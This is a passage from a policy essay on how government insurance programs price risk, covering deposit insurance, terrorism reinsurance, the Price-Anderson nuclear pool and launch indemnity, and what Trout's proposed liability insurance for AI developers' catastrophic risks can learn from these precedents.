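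If examiners went easy on a well-connected bank, its premium would be too low, and secrecy would keep the public from finding out. The FDIC does publish how often banks in each category failed, but only years later and without names. Tying premiums to the ratings also gives banks another reason to contest how examiners set them. In 2026 the regulators revised the CAMELS rating system for the first time in thirty years, to concentrate on what they called material financial risks. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the term was undefined. The FFIEC (2026), the regulators' joint council, announced the final version on December 4. The regulator of national banks will keep using the old system until it adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould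 Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

### What it costs a bank to look weak

The best evidence that banks fear being seen as weak comes from their reluctance to take emergency loans from central banks and governments. Armantier, Ghysels, Sarkar and Shrader (2015) studied American banks in 2007 and 2008, in "Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis". A bank could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window at a posted rate. From December 2007 it could also bid for loans against the same collateral in Federal Reserve auctions, where many banks borrowed at once and none stood out. Since banks could already borrow at the posted rate, they should never have bid above it, but they did. The researchers estimate that banks would pay about 44 basis points extra to avoid the window, and 126 after Lehman Brothers collapsed. On a $1 billion loan for 28 days,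 that is about $340,000 and $980,000.

Besides those figures on bankers' fears, there is evidence from 1932 of how depositors behaved. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, had been lending to banks in secret until Congress made it name some of them. Anbil (2018), in "Managing stigma during a financial crisis", found that the named banks lost 5% to 7% more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. Most deposits were uninsured then, so the effect would probably be smaller at a modern bank with mostly insured customers. It could be far larger at a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were uninsured.

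Regulators have also set flat prices specifically to avoid revealing which firms are weak. In October 2008 the US Treasury bought $125 billion of shares in nine of the largest banks at the same time and on the same terms, with a 5% dividend for the first five years. Some of the nine said they did not need the money. Officials wanted all of them to take it so that accepting it would not identify the weak banks, and the stronger banks accepted terms meant for weaker ones.

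Banks can choose not to borrow from the discount window, but insurance premiums are compulsory. A bank cannot hide its risk by refusing to be rated, so a secret premium does not drive away the banks that most need the cover.

### Limits on exact pricing

Even a regulator with no fear of runs could not price every bank's risk exactly. Flannery (1991), in "Pricing deposit insurance when the insurer measures bank risk with error", studied the effect of measurement error.

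Errors in examiners' ratings weaken a bank's incentive to reduce its risk. Suppose half of a fund's banks have an expected loss of $3 million a year each, the other half have $1 million, and examiners misclassify one in five banks in each group. Banks labeled "risky" then cost the fund $2.6 million a year on average, and banks labeled "safe" cost $1.4 million. If the insurer charges those averages, a risky bank that reforms saves the fund $2 million a year, but its own premium falls by only $0.72 million on average, because it might have had the wrong label before or might get the wrong one afterwards.

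The insurer could restore the full $2 million reward by charging $3.67 million and $0.33 million, but one safe bank in five would then pay eleven times as much as other equally safe banks. Measurement error is therefore a reason to narrow the gap between prices if the regulator wants the banks under each label to cover their own expected losses, and to widen the gap if it wants to reward improvement. Measurement error justifies a flat price only when the labels are no better than guesses, which some people say is true for AI developers.

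In "Is fairly priced deposit insurance possible?", Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) modeled an insurer that cannot see a bank's risk and has to induce each bank to reveal it, for instance by offering a lower premium in return for more capital. A risky bank will reveal its risk only if it gains by doing so. A competitive industry has no spare profits to reward it with, so the insurer has to subsidize some banks. They concluded that, except in a special case, fair risk-based pricing cannot work in a deregulated industry. Freixas and Rochet (1998) used more general assumptions in "Fair pricing of deposit insurance. Is it possible? Yes. Is it desirable? No." They found that fair prices could exist but that some cross-subsidy between banks left society better off.

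Both results depend on the insurer learning about risk from the banks' own choices. The FDIC sends in examiners, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

### Surcharges with the banks' names on them

Regulators publish one charge bank by bank, the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has named these banks every year since 2011. The November 2024 list had 29 banks, with surcharges from 1% of risk-weighted assets to 2.5% for JPMorgan Chase. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 2.5% surcharge must hold $25 billion more capital, but unlike a premium, that money stays with the bank.

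Topping the list of global systemically important banks did not cause depositors to run from JPMorgan Chase. The capital surcharge for listed banks depends on a bank's size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other banks and how hard it would be to replace. These factors measure how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is. A high surcharge may reassure depositors, who can take it to mean that the government would step in. Regulators can publish the size of a possible loss much more safely than its probability.

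The Federal Reserve comes closer to publishing the probability that a bank will fail. Each year it estimates how much every large American bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, then sets and publishes a capital requirement for each that depends on the result. In May 2009 it announced that ten of the nineteen largest banks needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. The announcement calmed markets, but revealing the shortfalls was much less dangerous because the Treasury had already promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise.

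Because publication shows banks exactly which figures count, some shrink the relevant business at the end of the year, when regulators measure it. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which designs the surcharge, proposed using averages over the year instead.

### Pension insurance

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a US agency, pays the pensions of workers whose employer goes bankrupt with an underfunded plan. Its loss depends on the plan's shortfall and the chance that the employer fails, but its premium reflects only the shortfall. In 2025 a single-employer plan paid $106 per member, plus $52 for every $1,000 of shortfall, up to a limit per member. A plan with 1,000 members and a $5 million shortfall owed $366,000. The agency's expected loss on that plan was about $5,000 if the employer had a 0.1% chance of failing that year, and about $500,000 if it had a 10% chance.

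In 2005 the Bush administration proposed measuring a pension plan's shortfall more strictly if the employer had a poor credit rating. In 2011 the Obama administration asked Congress to let the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation set premiums by the employer's financial condition, and expected the change to raise $16 billion over ten years. Employers' groups objected that a government agency would grade private companies and charge them more when they were already in trouble. Congress instead raised premiums for everyone in 2012 and 2013.

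The worry that risk-based premiums would expose weak companies was justified only for some companies. If a company already had a public credit rating, investors would have learned nothing new from a premium based on it, so the company's objection was really to the cost. Many smaller employers had no rating, and the agency would have had to create one. Bank regulators already had examiners and a confidential grade for every bank, so they could start charging by risk without telling the public anything.

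The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which reformed deposit insurance, also raised the flat pension insurance premium from $19 to $30 per member, regardless of the employer's chance of failing.

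## Terrorism insurance: no premium before, a surcharge after

Like the reactor pool, the federal terrorism insurance program collects money only after a loss, so it never has to decide which customers are riskier to insure. Its surcharge on commercial policies is the same percentage for a Manhattan skyscraper and a Nebraska machine shop.

Congress created the program in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The government acts as a reinsurer, insuring insurance companies, but the subsidy reaches the owners of buildings that terrorists might attack.

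### From an attack to a surcharge

According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published by the US Treasury, the rules work in this order:

1. Insurers that sell most kinds of commercial property and liability cover must offer to include terrorism on broadly the same terms as other risks. They choose the price, within state rules, and customers can decline. Employers can't decline it in workers' compensation policies, because every state requires those policies to cover terrorism.
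2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the homeland security secretary and decides whether to certify it as terrorism. The attackers must have meant to coerce the public or influence the government, and the attack must have caused at least $5 million in insurance losses.
3. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks in that year cost the industry at least $200 million.
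4. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned on eligible policies the year before.
5. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
6. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays more. If claims came to $125 billion, about a fifth would go unpaid.
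7. The Treasury recovers its money through a surcharge on all eligible policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover.

No Treasury secretary has ever certified an attack, so steps 3 to 7 remain untested.

### One attack in dollars

Suppose a truck bomb in a financial district causes $12 billion of insured losses, which fall equally on three insurers of different sizes.

| Insurer | Eligible premiums | Deductible | Loss | Government pays | Insurer pays |
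|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| B | $10 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| C | $25 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $4.0 billion |
| Total | | | $12 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

The Treasury then compares the $8 billion that insurers paid with the retention amount, which is the total of all insurers' deductibles averaged over three years, or $58.7 billion for 2026. Since the insurers paid far less than that, the Treasury must recover its whole $4 billion plus 40%, or $5.6 billion.

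Eligible premiums totaled $327 billion in 2025, so the Treasury needs to collect 1.7% of one year's premiums. If it collects the money over two years, the surcharge is about 0.86% a year. A machine shop in rural Nebraska that pays $20,000 a year for commercial insurance would owe $171 a year, or $342 in all. Insurer C's customers would pay the same percentage, although C received nothing from the government.

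The owner of a tower next to the bombed building, with a $2 million premium, would owe $17,100 a year. That is a hundred times the machine shop's surcharge because the premium is a hundred times larger. But most of a commercial premium covers risks such as fires and injured workers, so the surcharge is a poor measure of the chance of an attack.

The government would collect $1.6 billion more than it paid out, so other commercial policyholders, rather than taxpayers, would subsidize the losses from an attack of this size.

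### The largest attacks

Taxpayers are more exposed when the attack is bigger. The amount the Treasury must recover, before it adds the 40%, is

the smaller of *G* and *R* − *I*, or zero if *I* exceeds *R*,

where *G* is what the government paid, *I* what insurers paid and *R* the retention amount. Suppose an attack costs $100 billion and the government and the insurers each pay half. The Treasury must recover only $8.7 billion, for which it would collect $12.2 billion in surcharges. It may recover the other $41.3 billion, but it doesn't have to.

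The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act provides free government protection against the worst attacks and leaves a future Treasury secretary to decide who will pay. A risk-based premium would have charged the owners of likely targets for that protection every year.

### Why Congress charged nothing

Before September 2001, commercial policies generally covered terrorism without mentioning it. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of that. Reinsurers and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from new policies. Banks are reluctant to lend against a building that an uninsured attack could destroy, and Congress wrote in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 that the lack of coverage "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction." The act provided federal reinsurance with no upfront premium. A premium would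 have raised the price of terrorism coverage, which Congress was trying to lower.

Nobody had a good basis for setting a premium either. Fire insurers can learn from thousands of fires a year, but there had been only one attack on this scale. Terrorists also choose their targets, so guards at one building may lead them to attack another. Still, Congress could have set a few broad categories without exact estimates, since a Manhattan tower was clearly more exposed than a machine shop in Nebraska. Missing data is therefore only part of the explanation.

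Congress also described the program as temporary. It was to run for three years, until the end of 2005, while private insurers rebuilt their capacity and learned to price the risk. A federal rating system would hardly have been worth building for three years. Congress has since extended the program four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting America* notes that insurers greatly expanded their financial capacity over those years, but with little apparent progress toward a private replacement.

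The groups behind each renewal all benefit from the program. Insurers get free reinsurance, property owners get cheaper cover, and lenders get better-protected collateral. In 2026 the main associations of insurers, commercial building owners and bankers all lobbied for another extension. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did too, in *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026), a letter to the Senate Banking Committee. Insurers also have leverage because they might withdraw again if the program lapsed.

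The payers have almost no reason to object. If an attack like the one above happened once every twenty years, the machine shop's surcharge would average $17 a year. The owner wouldn't get a bill until after an attack, when opposing it would look ungenerous. This is close to what Wilson called client politics, in which a few gain and many pay.

But Congress has also reduced the subsidy to the program's clients. The program originally had no minimum industry loss before federal payments could begin. Congress set one at $50 million for 2006 and had raised it to $200 million by 2020. It also cut the federal share from 90% to 80%. Deductibles rise automatically with premiums, which raised the retention amount from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. Premium growth therefore shrinks the subsidy, unlike in unemployment insurance, where inflation enlarges it because the federal wage base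 stays fixed.

### What private insurers charge

Private insurers have to price the terrorism losses they keep, but policies accounting for about 31% of premiums include terrorism coverage at no additional charge, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Where insurers did charge, the average was between 2.3% and 2.8% of the policy's premium from 2023 to 2025. The average ranged from under 1.5% in some states to more than 3% in others, and varied by industry.

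Owners whose buildings look like targets often buy a separate policy that covers only terrorism. In 2025 these policies cost an average of $554 per $1 million of cover, against $27 for terrorism cover inside an ordinary policy. The averages somewhat exaggerate the price difference between similar buildings, because they include insurers that companies set up to cover themselves, whose prices are not market prices. The gap was still large among the bigger domestic insurers, at $484 against $20.

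Private insurers distinguish between exposed and unexposed customers, even though the government does not. Separate policies under the program made up 13% of terrorism premiums in 2025 but only about 1% of the property cover.

Federal reinsurance still distorts these prices, because an insurer bears only a fifth of its losses above the deductible. Suppose insurer A, which has a $1 billion deductible, already covers $1 billion of buildings on one city block and considers insuring a $500 million tower there. If an attack destroyed the block, the tower would add only $100 million to A's own loss. If the chance of such an attack is one in a thousand each year, the tower's expected loss is $500,000 a year, of which A bears $100,000. The government bears the other $400,000 and, after most attacks, would recover its share of the losses from businesses all over the country.

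A competitor can therefore push A's price for the tower well below its expected loss. Insurer C, with a $5 billion deductible, would bear the whole $500 million if it insured little else on the block. The subsidy depends partly on which insurer covers the building and is largest where an insurer has already concentrated its risk.

Insurers other than those owned by their customers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or $2.8 billion a year, and the federal program received none of it. This doesn't prove that they overcharged, because twenty-three years is too short to test a price for events this rare. Paying $40 billion after a major attack once every twenty years would cost them an average of $2 billion a year, before any return on the capital they hold for it.

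### Would a premium drive customers away?

The Congressional Budget Office says that risk-based premiums would reward owners for taking precautions, but it also argues that underpriced terrorism cover helps keep businesses in districts that look dangerous. Firms that work close together exchange ideas and support one another's innovation, and high premiums in city centers could scatter them.

The case for rewarding precautions is weaker for terrorism than for leaking fuel tanks, because a landlord who installs barriers may only move the attack to the next building. But some precautions, such as stronger glass and better exits, reduce the damage without diverting the attack. The possible loss also depends on where a company puts its offices and how many workers it gathers in one place, so prices could still change behavior.

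The industry replies that cover would become more expensive and fewer customers would buy it. Aon, an insurance broker, told the Treasury that the program had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80% and raised the share of customers who buy it by roughly 130%. The Treasury counted a similar rise, from 27% of policies in 2003 to about 60% in 2006. But insurers were rebuilding their capital in those years and there was no second attack, so prices would probably have fallen somewhat even without the program.

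Comparing the program with having no program also doesn't show the effect of a modest premium. Suppose again that the government pays $4 billion once every twenty years, an expected cost of $200 million a year. Spread evenly over $327 billion of premiums, this is 0.06%, or $12 a year for the machine shop. Almost nobody would cancel a policy over that. But an even charge would keep the cross-subsidy and only collect the money before the attack instead of after it.

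A risk-based premium would cost the owners of likely targets far more. If all the exposure came from policies with 2% of total premiums, their owners would have to pay about 3.1% of premium, or $61,000 a year for the tower. Marsh, another broker, says that terrorism cover often adds 2% to 4% to a property premium, so the charge might roughly double the cost of that cover. Some owners would drop it, but others could not because their lenders require it. BOMA International (2026), which represents commercial building owners, said in a January press release urging renewal that many of its members rely on terrorism cover to meet lenders' requirements. That weakens the warning about customers leaving, at least for mortgaged buildings.

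Take-up already looks different depending on how one measures it. The table excludes workers' compensation and insurers owned by their customers.

| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 79% | 76% |
| Premiums | 58% | 56% |
| Property limits (the most the policies would pay) | 51% | 41% |
| Liability limits | 59% | 77% |

The fall in property cover is large for a single year, and the federal rules did not change between 2024 and 2025. The Treasury could not tell whether the fall came from general insurance market conditions or from choices specific to terrorism.

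Take-up also hints at adverse selection. In 2025, terrorism cover applied to 52% of insured property value in the Northeast, against 35% in the South and West. If only exposed owners bought cover, any government charge for reinsurance would fall on a shrinking group. The surcharge avoids this problem because customers pay it even if they decline the cover.

Past changes to the program suggest that the market can adapt to gradual cost increases. GAO found that the market stayed stable as the government's exposure fell and insurers' exposure rose. The Treasury observed no disruption from the changes Congress made in 2015. An association of mutual insurers warned that much larger deductibles would make terrorism cover a "bet the company" risk for all but the biggest firms. A premium would not have that effect, since it is a predictable yearly cost and leaves the insurer's loss after an attack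 unchanged.

### Renewal before the end of 2027

The program expires on December 31, 2027, but the deadline affects customers earlier. A one-year policy that starts in July 2027 runs six months past it, and insurers have sometimes added clauses that cancel terrorism cover if the program lapses. Congress let the program lapse for about two weeks at the turn of 2015. According to BOMA International, some borrowers fell into technical default and financing slowed, though the association has an interest in making the lapse sound serious.

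On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program by seven years, to 2034. The ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports that the bill would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029. It would also require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider whether to certify an attack, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Flood of Nebraska, said that a program with a public backstop should have rules that protect taxpayers. Raising the certification minimum does little to protect them, because the government already pays nothing until the industry's losses reach $200 million.

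On September 28, after a 24–0 committee vote, the Senate passed its own bill to extend the program to 2034 by unanimous consent. The House and Senate must still reconcile their bills (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), which differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Neither the press coverage of the bills nor the lobbying groups' statements mention a premium for the federal reinsurance.

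## Equal charges on every reactor: the Price-Anderson pool

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents, also raises most of its money after a loss. Only the owners of other large reactors pay the charge, unlike the terrorism surcharge, which falls on businesses of every kind. These owners run the same kind of plant, so they can recognize a careless operator and perhaps restrain one. They owe the same amount for each reactor, whatever its age, design or safety record.

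### One accident, ninety-five bills

If a reactor accident harms the public, compensation comes from these sources in order:

1. The owner must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. Only American Nuclear Insurers, a syndicate of insurance companies, sells it.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts owes an equal share of the excess. This is a retrospective premium, which members of a pool owe only after one of them has had a loss.
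3. Once the pool runs out, the owners owe nothing more. Congress has committed itself to deciding whether to provide further relief.

The Code of Federal Regulations caps the retrospective premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident and $24,714,000 in any one calendar year. If claims exceed the whole pool, each reactor owes up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool and puts its size at about $15 billion. With the surcharge and the site insurance, the total is about $16.3 billion.

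The table shows what one reactor would owe for an accident at another owner's plant. The last two rows use the lowest and highest estimates owners have made of the damage from the worst accident at their own plants. Those estimates come from a draft report to Congress that the NRC's chairman, Hanson, approved in his *Response Sheet* (2021).

| Damage to the public | Pool pays | Each reactor owes | Calendar years to pay | Left for Congress |
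|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (Three Mile Island, 1979) | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.8 million | 1 | $0 |
| $6.05 billion | $5.55 billion | $58.4 million | 3 | $0 |
| $56.8 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | 7 | $40.5 billion |

The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same share as everyone else. So does the owner of San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer generates electricity but remains in the pool. A company with ten reactors would owe $1.66 billion for the largest accident in the table, payable at up to $247 million a year.

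Some owners might not be able to pay. This concern came up in *Senate Hearing 107-666* because the payments make up most of the coverage but fall due only after an accident. Owners must prove to the NRC every year that they could pay, such as with a letter of credit or a cash flow statement. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay the premium itself, claim the company's property and suspend its license. The draft that Hanson approved estimated that the companies it examined could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor, so today's yearly limit is near the bottom of that range.

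### How the pool replaced the government

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, and suppliers such as General Electric supported a limit on liability. The act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government covering the $500 million above what insurers would pay. The government's charge for this cover was $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, or about $90,000 for a large reactor. The fee rose with a reactor's size but did not depend on how well it was run.

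In 1975 Congress created the industry pool and set each reactor's share at up to $5 million. It kept the $560 million cap, so each reactor that joined reduced what the government might owe. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the pool could raise $400 million. Site insurance had grown to $160 million, so the industry could cover the full $560 million, and the federal promise to large reactors effectively ended. The equal charge began as a way to move the risk from taxpayers to the industry, although it also created a cross-subsidy among the owners.

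Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the act was badly underfunded for a serious accident and that deferring the premiums allocated the risk unfairly. A year later Congress raised each reactor's maximum deferred premium from $5 million to $63 million, a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening owners. A 2005 law and later adjustments for inflation brought the maximum to $158 million.

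Other countries have left more of the risk with governments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty that calls for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million at the national level and €300 million from its member states collectively. The American pool can raise several times as much from reactor owners alone.

### Why every reactor owes the same

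The law divides the damage "equally," in the words of the Congressional Research Service, so an owner's share depends only on how many reactors it has. Insurers' ignorance of the risk can't fully explain the equal shares, because American Nuclear Insurers varies its site premiums according to a reactor's type, size and containment, the people and property nearby, and the plant's record of radiation releases and regulatory performance. It relies mainly on its underwriters' judgment because there have been few accidents to learn from. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. For the industry pool, the same insurers charge every reactor a flat fee, $30,000 in 2019, to cover administration and possible defaults.

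A better explanation is that the yearly stakes are small. The draft that Hanson approved puts the probability of core damage at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. If one such accident in ten exhausted the pool, and smaller claims are ignored, membership would have an expected cost of about $80,000 a year per reactor. If a risk-based formula charged the safest reactors half as much, their owners would save about $40,000 a year per reactor, less than 4% of the average site premium. Few owners would think that saving worth a fight over which reactors are dangerous.

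Owners of safe reactors may also have wanted to avoid a ranking. A strong bank can gain depositors when people worry about a weak one, but a public list of the worst reactors might frighten people living near any reactor. The NRC licenses every reactor as safe enough to run, so if it charged one reactor three times as much as another, it would have to explain why the first was still operating.

In 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to set up a risk-based retrospective premium for companies that supply or transport nuclear equipment. The premium would fund the American contribution to an international compensation scheme after accidents abroad. By 2021 the department had not issued a final rule. The delay may have had several causes, but an equal charge per reactor would have taken much less work.

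### Small and modular reactors

Charging per reactor was reasonable while most reactors were large. Newer designs include much smaller reactors that a company could install in groups. Since 2005 the law has counted a group at one site as a single reactor if each unit has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and the group's total is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The table shows the resulting maximum charges, without the 5% surcharge.

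| Plant | Total capacity (megawatts) | Maximum owed to the pool | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-megawatt reactor | 100 | $158 million | $1.58 million |
| One 1,200-megawatt reactor | 1,200 | $158 million | $0.13 million |
| Four 300-megawatt reactors | 1,200 | $158 million | $0.13 million |
| Four 350-megawatt reactors | 1,400 | $632 million | $0.45 million |
| Twelve 90-megawatt reactors | 1,080 | $0 | $0 |

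Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the pool, and the government still promises up to $500 million for an accident at one of them. Their owners need site insurance of $185 per kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by a factor of 1 to 2 that rises with the nearby population. A reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat needs $55.5 million of cover in a thinly populated area, $66.6 million at the next step up, and the $74 million maximum in a dense area. This formula is crude, but unlike the pool's charge, it reflects how many people an accident could harm.

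Because these designs were about to arrive, the NRC recommended in 2021 that Congress extend the act for ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065. Congress can still amend the charges before then, but unlike the flood and terrorism insurance programs, the act has no earlier deadline that would force Congress to review them.

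### Do owners police one another?

Equal charges weaken an owner's incentive to prevent accidents. If new equipment at one reactor cuts the yearly chance of an accident that exhausts the pool by one in ten thousand, the pool's expected loss falls by $1.5 million a year. Because the 95 reactors share losses equally, the owner saves only 1/95 of that, or about $16,000.

Owners have other reasons to be careful. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million and took twelve years, and the NRC can shut down a plant that breaks its rules. Individual liability would not provide the full incentive either, because an owner solely responsible for a $15 billion accident might go bankrupt before paying.

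Some people think equal exposure makes the industry safer. Reddy argues in a Substack essay on insurance and AI that the shared premium gave every operator a stake in the others' safety and a strong incentive to monitor them. Operators do this monitoring through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to inspect its own plants and spread good practice.

In principle, the pool gives owners a reason to pay for inspections together. An owner saves the same $16,000 whether the improvement happens at its own reactor or at another owner's. No owner would pay by itself to inspect another's plant for that saving, but if owners split the cost of an inspector equally across all 95 reactors, each owner pays 1/95 of the cost and gets 1/95 of the benefit for each reactor it owns.

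But the sums are too small to explain why INPO exists. On the assumptions above, the industry faces a 0.05% yearly chance of an accident that exhausts the pool. Halving that chance would save the members an average of about $3.8 million a year, or less than $70,000 for each of the 56 sites operating in 2020, which would not pay for a serious inspection program.

The timing doesn't fit well either. The pool dates from 1975, but the industry created INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Site insurance covered all the liability claims from that accident, so no other owner paid a retrospective premium, which would have been at most $5 million per reactor. But the accident damaged public confidence in every reactor and brought the threat of much stricter regulation.

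Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprisingly successful system of self-regulation that grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on what AI policy can learn from nuclear power, cites a case from the book in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the constant threat of government action, and a "fragile public trust" that the operators share, but does not list the retrospective premium as a cause.

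INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Even if shared liability did make reactors safer, that benefit would not require equal charges. A pool could charge a dangerous reactor twice as much as a safe one, and every owner would still have to pay for an accident at another owner's reactor.

### The industry's own property insurer

Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has also required owners to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion, to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant. They all buy this coverage from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, or insurer owned by its customers. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that, according to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities.

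NEIL's members share one another's losses, as members of the liability pool do, but NEIL makes them join INPO and accept its inspections. Industry observers say NEIL also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, as bank regulators do with theirs, so outsiders can't easily check how much a poor rating adds to a member's premium.

The members also have more reason to care about fair prices at NEIL than in the liability pool. An owner that overpays for property cover loses money every year, whereas the pool's cross-subsidy has not yet cost any owner money, because no accident has led to a retrospective premium.

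American Nuclear Insurers can charge a dangerous plant a higher premium, but each owner's refund depends on the whole industry's claims. The insurer puts about 75% of each owner's standard premium into a reserve for ten years, then refunds part of it, with larger refunds when the industry has few claims. In July 2018 owners got back just over $53 million, or 92% of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008.

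### What Trout takes from the nuclear precedent

Trout proposes a similar liability regime for AI developers. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove the developer was at fault, and exclusive, so nobody else would be liable. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

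A cap on liability may not weaken the incentive to be careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and make insurers cover the difference. He suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would reduce AI work without making companies more careful. Split among 95 reactors, $200 billion would be $2.1 billion each, more than thirteen times the present maximum charge, and an AI pool would have only a few members to share it.

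Another of his arguments for compulsory insurance is that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A yearly premium would make them pay for a risk they would otherwise discount. But this works only if the money is due in advance, because a developer that thinks an accident is nearly impossible will also expect never to owe a retrospective premium. The argument therefore supports something like the nuclear industry's site insurance, not its equal pool.

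Trout expects insurers to share the risk through a single syndicate, as they do for reactors. With no competitors to copy its work, the syndicate would have a reason to model accidents, inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. To limit its monopoly power, he suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. He says one is unlikely to form without a carefully designed government insurance mandate.

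The 2024 paper treats the nuclear regime as a success and says little about where the comparison fails. Trout concedes that insurance cannot fully replace regulation and that some AI risks are uninsurable. For those risks, a companion paper, Trout (2024), proposes the government as insurer of last resort, citing terrorism reinsurance and nuclear indemnity as precedents.

His 2025 article points to a more important difference, although he doesn't present it as one. He describes AI developers as in an "existential race" for market share, which distorts their research spending. When reactor owners set up INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing safety methods or admitting problems to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have more to hide from an inspector who worked for their rivals.

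*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also points out that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs. Trout suggests defining critical occurrences by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and property affected. Settling the definition took decades even for reactors, where the danger comes from a physical release of radiation. Congress did not make clear that the act covered a precautionary evacuation until 1988, thirty-one years after the original law.

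## Cheap cover as support for strategic industries

A government may underprice its cover on purpose because it wants an industry to exist, or to survive against foreign rivals with state support. The United States had this motive when it promised cover to reactor owners in 1957, and governments also compete by insuring their exporters cheaply. A cheap guarantee is convenient because, unlike a grant, it needs no money until there is a loss. American launch companies, airlines and vaccine makers have received similar help.

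### Free cover above a rocket's insurance

In 1988 Congress agreed that the government would pay claims against launch companies if a commercial rocket injured people or damaged property on the ground. GAO describes the goal as a competitive American launch industry at minimal cost to taxpayers.

The company must first buy insurance up to the "maximum probable loss". The U.S. Code's *51 U.S.C. § 50914 Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* leaves the amount to the transportation secretary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates it for each launch. For harm to the public, FAA rules define this loss as the largest one with at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The government charges no fee for its promise to cover claims above that amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, which GAO (2012) put at about $2.7 billion after inflation.

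Suppose the maximum probable loss is $20 million for a small rocket launched from a remote coast and $200 million for a large one that flies past a city. The large rocket's operator must buy ten times as much insurance, and could reduce that cost by choosing a safer flight path. Both operators then get the same federal cover for free, despite the difference in risk.

Free government cover is worth about the same to a safe launch operator as to a risky one, because most of the benefit is the use of the government's ability to borrow. The FAA sets the insurance requirements for safe and dangerous rockets at the same probability, so claims should reach the government in at most one launch in ten million, unless the law's $500 million ceiling on required insurance applies. Even if every such accident used up the whole $2.7 billion of government cover, the expected cost would be $270 a launch,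 which is hardly worth billing. A private insurer would charge far more because it would have to hold capital against the loss. At only 0.1% of the cover, the price would be $2.7 million.

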